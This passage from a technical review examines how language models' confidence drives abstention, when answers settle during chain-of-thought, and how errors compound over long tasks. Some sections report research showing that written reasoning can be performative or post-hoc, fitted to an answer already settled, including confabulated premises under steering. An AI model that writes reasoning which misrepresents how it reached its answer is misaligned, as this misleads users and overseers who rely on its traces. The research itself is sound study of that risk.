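Kumaran, Daw and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They gave 1,000 short factual questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

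In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of each model's chosen option as its confidence, then used separate questions to rescale this confidence to match the model's accuracy. They also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither measure could reflect a decision to abstain, because the models had not yet been given that choice.

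The second phase repeated the questions with abstention as option 5. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it answered when it could abstain.

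Confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions much better than the other measures the researchers tried, such as question difficulty, wording and how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of these measures. The researchers also fitted a curve for the chance of abstaining at each confidence level. For GPT-4o, the curve crossed 50% at about 77% confidence, which they interpret as an implicit threshold. The chance of abstaining fell gradually, by about 12 percentage points for a 10-point rise in confidence.

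The exact threshold depends on the fit. In a simpler fit with confidence as the only predictor, the published coefficients give GPT-4o a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%.

A threshold of 77% would be right for a penalty of 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3 points. The same calculation gives very different penalties for the four models.

| Model | Share of questions on which it abstained | Fitted threshold | Penalty that this threshold would suit |
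|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.6 |

The prompt mentioned no points, so none of these thresholds is right or wrong. They show that the same cautious wording produced different levels of caution in different models.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, which left little to predict. The finding that confidence predicts abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstained fairly often. Llama's behaviour was closer to the behaviour reported in RiskEval.

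### Changing the confidence and changing the threshold

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that confidence affects the choice, so the third phase used steering on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers averaged the model's activations separately over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence questions, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They added this direction, or its opposite, to the model's activations while it processed 500 other questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

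This is a large effect, but the direction may represent more than confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high-confidence questions as those where the probability of the best answer most exceeded the probability of abstaining. The chosen answer's probability averaged 0.64 in the high-confidence group and 0.29 in the low-confidence group, but the probability of abstaining also differed, averaging 0.12 and 0.27. Some of the steering effect could therefore come from pushing the model directly towards or away from abstaining.

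A further analysis has the same problem. It attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. But its measure of the shift included the change in the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome the shift was meant to explain.

In the fourth phase, the prompt gave a threshold T between 0% and 100%. The model had to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, then answer if the estimate was above T and choose option 5 if it was below. All four models abstained more often as T rose. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

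T₅₀ = 1.80 × C − 97.6

where C is its confidence from the first phase, in per cent. At 80% confidence this gives a T₅₀ of about 46%. A model following the instruction would have answered at every threshold up to 80%, but GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the prompt told it to abstain below 46%. Even at 100% confidence, the formula gives only 82%. Much of this caution brought little benefit, since raising the threshold by 10 points improved accuracy on the answered questions by only about 1.1 points.

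This doesn't prove that GPT-4o disobeyed. C is a figure that the researchers rescaled, and the model's silent estimate may have been lower.

At the same 80% confidence, T₅₀ was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. These figures leave out the effect of question difficulty, which the researchers also fitted. Without that effect, DeepSeek appears to follow the instruction almost exactly. Including it for a question of average difficulty raises DeepSeek's T₅₀ to about 96%, which means the model is too willing to answer.

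With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention, and the researchers used the one that made Gemma abstain every time. Gemma could follow the instruction, but whether it did depended on wording changes that didn't alter the meaning.

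### Reported confidence as readiness to commit

In these experiments, verbal confidence was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it unexpectedly still improved predictions of when a model would abstain. Kumaran (2026) followed this up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The models first answered a question and, in a separate request, reported their confidence. Later, they saw their answer again and chose either to commit to it, in which case it would be shown to a fictitious user, or to abstain.

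For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated two AUROCs on the same questions, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating answers to which the model later commits from those on which it abstains. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

For example, Qwen 3's reported percentages on short factual questions had an AUROC of 0.88 for the decision and 0.63 for correctness, a gap of +0.25. Its token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 for the decision and 0.73 for correctness, a gap of −0.06. The table gives the gaps for the four models that answered without a reasoning trace. The factual questions have four options, and MMLU-Pro has harder questions with ten options.

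| Questions | Model | Verbal confidence, labels | Verbal confidence, percentages | Token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Factual | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Factual | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Factual | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
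| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

Verbal confidence usually predicted the decision much better than it predicted correctness. Gemma 4's percentages on MMLU-Pro were an exception because the model reported 100% confidence more than 98% of the time. Token-probability confidence showed no such gap on average, although it did for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on the factual questions.

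Kumaran found similar results in four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 in its thinking mode), each tested on four sets of questions. Verbal confidence had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. The models had access to their own reasoning traces both when reporting their confidence and when deciding whether to commit, so the same hedges in the traces could have influenced both responses.

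### Two explanations for the gap

Kumaran considers two explanations for why confidence predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness. In the first, verbal confidence is an imprecise estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold. This alone would produce the gap. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%, confidence predicts abstention perfectly, no matter how poorly it predicts correctness.

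Under the readiness account, verbal confidence also reflects a tendency to stand by the answer, unrelated to whether the answer is right. Kumaran prefers this explanation and tests it by removing the part of verbal confidence that token-probability confidence can predict, which leaves a residual. If a model reports 80% confidence when its token probabilities predict it would report 70%, the residual is +10 points.

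According to Kumaran, if the noisy-estimate account is right, the residual is only noise and should predict neither the decision nor correctness. If the readiness account is right, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness. With labelled confidence, the residual's median AUROC was 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness, which matches the readiness account.

The test separates the accounts less cleanly than this suggests. In Kumaran's version of the noisy-estimate account, the model compares its confidence with the threshold after noise has altered that confidence. Suppose the evidence supports two answers equally, at 70%, but noise turns one estimate into 80% and the other into 60%. With a threshold of 70%, the model commits to the first and abstains on the second. The residuals, +10 and −10 points, predict the decision perfectly but do not predict correctness at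 all, which is the pattern that is supposed to favour the readiness account.

Kumaran also points out that the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in several cases, and as low as 0.40. In those cases, answers with higher residual confidence were more likely to be wrong, which is hard to explain if the residual contains extra evidence about correctness. But the subtraction itself could cause this if token probabilities contain information about correctness that verbal confidence lacks, because subtracting them would leave a residual that tends to be slightly higher for wrong answers.

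The analysis shows that verbal confidence and the later decision share something that neither token probabilities nor correctness explains. This could reasonably be called "readiness to commit", but it could equally be an error in the model's estimate that affects both its report and its choice. Part of the similarity may also come from the procedure, since the model made both judgements while looking back at a finished answer, whereas the token probabilities came from when it was answering.

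Under either explanation, a user can take high verbal confidence as a better sign that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

### Traces of the decision inside Gemma

Kumaran also recorded Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. One probe used these activations to predict whether the model would later commit (AUROC 0.94), and a second used them to predict whether the answer was right (AUROC only 0.66). For Gemma 3, the AUROCs were 0.95 and 0.64. Gemma 4's verbal and token-probability confidence together predicted its decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that these measures did not contain.

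Most of this information was absent at the end of the question, where the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Kumaran concludes that the information appears largely after the model has answered. The comparison can't establish that, because the model reads the four options between the end of the question and its answer, and reading them may already have produced some of the information.

In Gemma 4, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, so moving the activations along one would barely change the other probe's output. When Kumaran placed the questions along the decision direction, they formed two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. This clustering is partly expected, because the direction was chosen to separate the questions the model answered from those on which it abstained. The AUROC is stronger evidence because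 it comes from questions the probe was not trained on.

Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along a direction for verbal confidence, after removing its overlap with the direction for token-probability confidence. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The direction came from activations recorded when the model had no option to abstain, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment. Steering along the direction specific to token-probability confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so both kinds of confidence seem to affect the choice.

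### How far the results agree

A model with a fixed confidence threshold would produce both groups' results. If it answered only when its confidence was above 77%, its confidence would perfectly predict its choices, as in the *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, and its abstention rate would be the same at every penalty, as in RiskEval. With a penalty of 10, it would answer questions at 80% confidence and lose an average of 1.2 points on each. With a penalty of 0.1, it would abstain on questions at 50% confidence, though answering them would have gained an average of 0.45 points each.

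The instructed thresholds show that a model's threshold isn't completely fixed. But a prompt such as "answer if you are more than 90% confident" gives the model its threshold, while a model given a penalty of 10 must first work out that it needs 91% confidence. The calculation is easy, especially for a reasoning model, but RiskEval doesn't show whether models attempted it. Stating the threshold alongside the penalty would help to distinguish a failure to calculate the threshold from a failure to act on it.

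The way a prompt presents abstention also strongly affects how often models abstain. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstention as one of five options and recommended caution, while Wang and colleagues mentioned it in a scoring rule and asked for a best answer. When Kumaran removed the cautious wording from the later commit-or-abstain prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions fell from 72.2% to 34.6%. In the image tests by Madhusudhan and colleagues, a warning about the consequences of a mistake made models abstain far more often, which a larger stated penalty in RiskEval did not. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* has a prompt that combines stated points with refusal as a numbered choice. Testing both layouts on the same models would measure how much of the conflict between results comes from wording.

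Question format probably isn't the main cause. RiskEval found the same lack of response on GPQA, which is multiple choice, as on HLE. Conversely, the reasoning models in Kumaran's study wrote free-form answers to HLE questions and still abstained more often when their answers were wrong than when they were right.

Differences between models may explain more. Llama 3.1 70B hardly ever abstained, even when abstaining was a listed option and the prompt encouraged caution. Only Gemini 3 Flash appears in both RiskEval and Kumaran's study of reported confidence. In RiskEval, it lowered its scores by answering too often at high penalties, but in Kumaran's tests it withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on all four sets of questions, so one model can show both patterns. None of these experiments includes a Claude model or any model released in the second half of 2026.

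The evidence that confidence influences whether a model abstains is fairly strong. It comes from using confidence measured beforehand to predict the choice, instructing models to apply confidence thresholds, and two steering experiments, though the steering covers only the Gemma models. The evidence applies mainly to models that are clearly offered the option to abstain.

There is much less evidence that the resulting choices suit the stakes. In Kumaran's tests on factual questions, GPT-4o withheld 84.6% of its wrong answers but also 65.1% of its right ones. With a point for each right answer and a small penalty for each wrong one, it would have scored higher by answering everything. Some reasoning models made the opposite mistake and answered too often. One was right on only 7% of HLE questions. No model abstained more than 46% of the time in any of the 16 cases, so this one showed the user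 at least 54% of its answers. At least 47% of all its answers were therefore both wrong and shown to the user.

An outside program can apply the right threshold, but it can't correct the confidence the model reports. Qwen3-Next in thinking mode still scored −0.369 on HLE with the rule imposed. It reported an average confidence of 94% on questions it mostly got wrong, so many of its wrong answers passed even the high thresholds.

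## Measurements of when the answer is settled inside the model

A doubt in a reasoning trace can change the answer only if the model writes it before settling on an answer. The decision experiments compared a model's confidence with its final choice but did not test when the model settled on that choice. Other researchers have estimated this point at anywhere from before the first word of reasoning to the last few tokens of the trace. Their estimates differ mostly because they used different questions and definitions of "settled".

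### Three ways to time an answer

The simplest method is forced answering, in which researchers such as Datta and colleagues cut the trace short and add a phrase like "Therefore, the final answer is". If the model gives the same answer after the first five sentences as after the full trace, those five sentences were enough to produce it. This doesn't prove that the model had stopped considering other answers, because the added phrase forces an answer when the model might have kept deliberating, and the model may just repeat the last candidate it wrote.

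Researchers can train a probe on activations from many traces to predict the model's final answer, then apply it at successive points in new traces without interrupting the model. Accurate early predictions show that the activations contain information about the final answer, but not that the answer is already fixed. The probe can be accurate early whenever the model's answers are predictable, even if each answer could still change until the end.

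Steering can show that a direction in the activations influences the answer. However, a strong enough push in any direction damages a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing would change half its answers to yes-or-no questions. Researchers therefore compare the result with equally strong pushes in random directions. Even a clear difference shows only what the direction does when researchers add it, and something else may determine the answer in an ordinary run.

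### Early on easy questions, gradually on hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answering on two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each trace up to a given step and asked it to identify the answer reached, if any. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

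On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering accurately predicted the final answer from the start of the trace, well before Gemini could find it in the text. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the answer formed as the model wrote.

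To quantify this, they measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose along the trace. A difference of zero means that each stretch of text raised both accuracies equally. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond questions. The contrast was much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, whose differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

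Difficulty also depends on the model. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether second thoughts in the text coincided with shifts in the probe's estimate. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's estimate for the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. The model still wrote second thoughts in these traces. Gemini labelled 2.0% of their steps as reconsidering, backtracking or having a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. The paper's abstract says such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but these rates differ only by a factor of about two.

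On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write reconsiderations after the probe's estimate had shifted, whereas GPT-OSS-120B tended to write them before. These patterns changed with the number of steps used in the comparison, so they can't establish whether written doubt causes a change of answer or reflects one that has already happened.

A high estimate from the probe doesn't always mean the answer is final. In a question about the output of a Python 3 command, the probe's estimate for one option rose to 90% while DeepSeek-R1 was reasoning from the rules of Python 2. At step 38 the model considered how Python 3 differs and changed its answer. Such reversals must be fairly rare, because stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens with the same loss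 of accuracy.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of competition maths, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. Let pᵢ be the probability of the likeliest first token of the answer when they cut the trace after sentence i. The change that sentence i brings is

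Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. If the probability is 0.10 with no reasoning and then 0.15, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.92 after four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where it rises by 0.70.

Every trace has a largest change, so the boundary is only meaningful if that change stands out. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest change stood out at a median of 4.6 times the second-largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma 4, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the boundary's position depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

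They dropped all traces in which the model already gave the right answer without reasoning, so the results exclude much of the immediate settling that Boppana and colleagues found on recall questions. They also kept only traces in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5, which favours traces with a large jump in confidence somewhere.

Text before the boundary clearly mattered. In many of its maths traces, gpt-oss-20b had fairly high confidence in one or more other answers before replacing them, and these traces were more than twice as long as those in which it went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, many sentences began with hedges or introduced another check, yet confidence in the forced answer stayed above the halfway point between its starting and final levels in every trace. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the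 answer without affecting it.

They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME, a hard maths competition. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same. When they cut the solution off at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, 61% stayed the same. Altering 50% of the numbers lowered these figures to 72% and 27%. So the earlier text mattered more, but the later text must have some effect, since damaging it changed 28% of the answers. The comparison is uneven, because the model still had an undamaged solution up to the boundary in the first condition but only damaged text in the second.

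If the text after the answer forms rarely matters, a program can cut it. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the final answer had formed. The abstract reports savings of up to 55% of the trace with negligible loss, while the conclusion gives up to 35%. The 55% figure matches the median saving for Gemma 4 on one of the maths sets. The loss of accuracy depends on how soon the program stops. On the same set, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

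### Reasoning written to fit an answer

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts reasoning, it may write reasoning that leads to that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models without reasoning training. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, sports, social behaviour and logic.

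The researchers averaged the model's activations just before the reasoning began, separately for questions it went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages was a direction that predicted the model's answers to new questions. For Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC was 0.999 on anachronisms, where reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and 0.878 on logic, where it raised accuracy by 24 points. Answers were harder to predict where the model needed the reasoning, much as in *Reasoning Theater*.

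Steering along this direction flipped answers more often than random steering. Two kinds of bad reasoning then appeared. In confabulation, the reasoning includes a false premise that supports the new answer. For example, when steered towards "yes" on a sports question, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

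Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning in support of a settled answer, because the model has to choose a falsehood that fits. But in a random sample of 200 steered traces, GPT-5-mini labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Those 108 could just as well come from a model whose reasoning the steering had damaged.

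Cox and colleagues also steered every token after the prompt, including the final answer, so some of the flips may come from steering the word "yes" or "no" directly. They acknowledge this and suggest a future test that stops steering before the answer. In gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model they tried, steering changed answers no more than random steering did.

Another of their experiments shows that changing the reasoning can change even a predictable answer. They replaced each model's reasoning with a version edited to imply the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probe had predicted the answers almost perfectly, this changed between 52% and 78% of them, depending on the model. Replacing the reasoning with three dots rarely changed the answer, so the models could answer without reasoning.

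### A shortcut that survives deliberation

The car-wash question may be a natural case of a settled answer, because nobody plants the wrong answer or steers the model towards it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the question 210 times, using five system prompts, with thinking mode on or off. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving, the correct answer, 10 times, and made no recommendation 6 times. Thinking mode helped only slightly, although it was on for nine of the ten correct answers. With a STAR framework prompt, which had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Jo's earlier study, the model recommended walking in every run.

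An early version of the experiment seemed to show that thinking helped much more. Jo had limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which cut off 31 traces before any answer appeared. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit disappeared.

Jo describes one trace in detail. The model considers walking speed, weather and effort, and mentions the decisive fact once: "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..." It doesn't work out where the car is, and its final answer is to walk. Mentioning the car was evidently not enough to override the shortcut, but a single trace can't show how often this happens.

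To look for the answer before the model wrote it, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The test covered only 22 of the 210 runs, 16 that ended in "walk" and 6 that ended in "drive". On activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 runs. On activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic, it answered "walk" for 4 of 23.

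The result is better evidence of a leaning towards walking than of a settled answer. The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk" and for 5 of the 6 that ended in "drive", so it did not distinguish the two outcomes even just before the model wrote them. Jo suggests that walking is the default and that long deliberation occasionally overrides it late. That fits the numbers, but the oracle might also be responding to the short distance in the question, which is absent from the unrelated prompts.

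Jo calls the evidence from activations preliminary and notes that it comes from one layer of one model, on one question, in a few runs that were not chosen at random. The trend across the trace was not statistically significant, so the study can't establish when the model committed to an answer. The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. When the activations included the recommendation itself, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in 2 of 16 if asked what answer the model would give.

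### Answers that form late

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that Qwen 2.5-3B and 7B almost never settled on an answer early. The models worked through 200 school maths problems from GSM8K, and Garcia stopped them after each step to ask for the answer. The 3B model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with its full solution. Only 3.5% of the answers it eventually got right were available after the first step, compared with 4.1% for the 7B model.

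Most of the apparent conflict with the earlier studies comes from differences in the tasks. A multi-step word problem has no answer to recall, and the solution can be any number, so a guess is almost never right. On a question with four options, a vague association can immediately favour one. Garcia's models were also small and had no reasoning training.

The measures differ too. Garcia counted only correct answers, so a model that settled on a wrong number after one step and kept it would not count as settled early. An answer that is missing after the first step may still be settled by the middle of the solution, where Scalena and colleagues often found the boundary.

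Other cases in which the answer settles late support the view that timing depends on the task. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that in calculations with carried digits, the forced answer usually became stably correct only near the end. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that had to choose between acting and abstaining. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probe did hardly better than a prediction from the text alone (AUROC 0.64 to 0.68, against 0.63), but it reached 0.976 at the end.

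A model can also settle on a wrong answer partway through its reasoning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) examined questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option scored highest from the midpoint of the reasoning to the end. Its lead could be small, however. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option had an average score of 0.285 and the right one 0.266.

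| Study | Models | Questions | When the answer became available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) | Yes-or-no questions | Mostly before the reasoning, less so for logic |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Recall; graduate-level science | From the start; gradually |
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B; gpt-oss-20b | Maths, logic and science that needed reasoning | After 13–23% of the trace; after 43–68% |
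| Garcia | Qwen 2.5-3B and 7B | School maths | Rarely after the first step |
| *Why2Speak* | A model choosing whether to act | Act or abstain | In the last quarter |

Garcia's main experiments also raise a problem for forced answering. When a solution had correct working but a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer from that line in all 200 cases. Qwen3-14B, which Scalena and colleagues also used, did so in 48% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. So once a trace contains a candidate answer, a forced answer may stay the same because the model is copying that candidate.

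Probes have a similar problem, because a probe that seems to detect a decision may be detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used artificial puzzles with several named candidates. They trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next candidate the model would mention. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, the next-candidate probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, close to chance.

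This doesn't explain the early results on recall questions. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was easier to predict than the option the model would mention next, even before it had named any option. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

### Whether later doubt can still change the answer

If a model working on the prednisone question settles on "50 mg" by its third sentence and writes in its fifth that it doesn't know the dog's weight, the doubt may come too late to affect the dose. The evidence suggests this is common, at least in maths. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first answer to problems from five maths sets. More than 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected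 a wrong one. This later text made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% understates how often the models corrected mistakes, because many of the passages followed answers that were already right. If 75 of 100 passages follow a right answer and two of the other 25 fix a wrong one, the models have corrected 8% of the mistakes. Kang and colleagues also counted all further reasoning, whether or not it expressed doubt.

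The finding that a hedge after the commitment boundary usually doesn't change the answer also doesn't show that it can't. Researchers find the boundary by looking back over a finished trace. If a hedge had led the model to a new answer, the largest jump in confidence might well have come after the hedge, which would then have counted as reasoning before the boundary. The Python example and the edited reasoning in the study by Cox and colleagues both show text overturning an answer that a probe had predicted with high confidence.

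None of these studies directly tests whether a hedge can change an answer that has already settled. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) comes close. It cut reasoning traces from models that take images and text, just before and just after each hesitation, and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. Confidence did not consistently fall after a hesitation. But the experiment held the answer fixed, so it couldn't show whether the hesitation would have changed the answer. *DoubtBench* (2026) put the doubt in the prompt instead. Across 423,600 responses, wording that encouraged self-doubt helped some models and harmed others, and the effect often weakened or reversed when the prompt already asked for visible reasoning.

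*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives written doubt a larger role than these results suggest. It argues that a model's internal uncertainty can't affect its later reasoning until the model writes it down, because each new token depends on the text so far. That claim is too strong, since the network also uses the activations it computed for earlier tokens, and steering confidence changed how often Gemma abstained even without any written doubt. But writing "the weight is missing" plausibly makes that fact easier for the model to use in the next sentence, if the answer isn't already settled.

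A direct test would have to identify the settling point without using the rest of the trace, for example with a probe. Researchers could then insert a hedge before or after that point, let the model continue many times, and compare the answers with those from traces that received a neutral sentence of the same length. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses part of this design. It adds "Wait, we need to reconsider" after a first attempt and compares the second attempts on questions where the model's token probabilities showed high or low uncertainty. Because the cue always follows a complete answer, the design can't compare doubt expressed before the answer has settled with doubt expressed after.

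## How an early wrong assumption spreads through many steps

If a model wrongly assumes that a dog weighs 10 kg, it can multiply correctly and still recommend the wrong dose. In a longer task, hundreds of later steps may depend on one such assumption. The simplest estimate of how often long tasks fail ignores this dependence because it treats each step as a separate chance to go wrong.

### The simple formula

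Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task that the model completes that often:

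n = ln s / ln p

At a 50% success rate, a model can complete tasks of about 69 steps when its per-step accuracy p is 0.99, and 693 steps when p is 0.999. If it must succeed 80% of the time, it can manage 22 steps at p = 0.99.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, describe a widely cited argument, made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun among others, that language models are bound to fail on long outputs because pⁿ shrinks towards zero. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, emphasise that small gains in p can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to single-step accuracy but makes the achievable task ten times as long.

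### What the formula leaves out

Mistakes can come in clusters. Suppose a model misreads its instructions in one attempt out of 100, gets every step of that attempt wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy per step is 99%, and it completes a 100-step task 99% of the time. If mistakes at the same rate were independent of each other, it would complete the task only 37% of the time.

A more general formula, which Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) use in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, can handle this case:

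P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₂ is the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did, p₃ is the chance that step 3 succeeds given that steps 1 and 2 did, and so on. In the example, p₁ is 0.99 and the others are 1. The simple formula is the special case where all these probabilities are equal.

Both formulas count a task as failed once it contains a mistake, even if the model later repairs it. Repair changes the outlook for long tasks. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error into correct work and a 10% chance of fixing work that contains one. In the long run, the work is correct for a share of the time equal to

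0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

The success rate therefore levels off instead of falling to zero, but only when the model can undo its mistakes. It can fix a draft of a computer program, for example, but not an email it has already sent.

Arbuzov and colleagues add that some tokens matter much more than others. If k of the n tokens in an answer are decisive, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

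where e_key is the error rate on the decisive tokens and e_non the rate on the rest. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens. With a 1% error rate on every token, its chance of being free of errors is about 0.004%. If only 10 tokens are decisive, with an error rate of 5%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%, the chance is about 59%.

This helps explain how models can write long, coherent answers, but Arbuzov and colleagues assembled the formula from other researchers' findings and did not fit it to data. Their optimism about long outputs also depends on the number of decisive tokens growing more slowly than the text. One study they cite found that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stayed the same in longer texts, the chance of success would still shrink towards zero, though more slowly.

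### Doubt that disappears between steps

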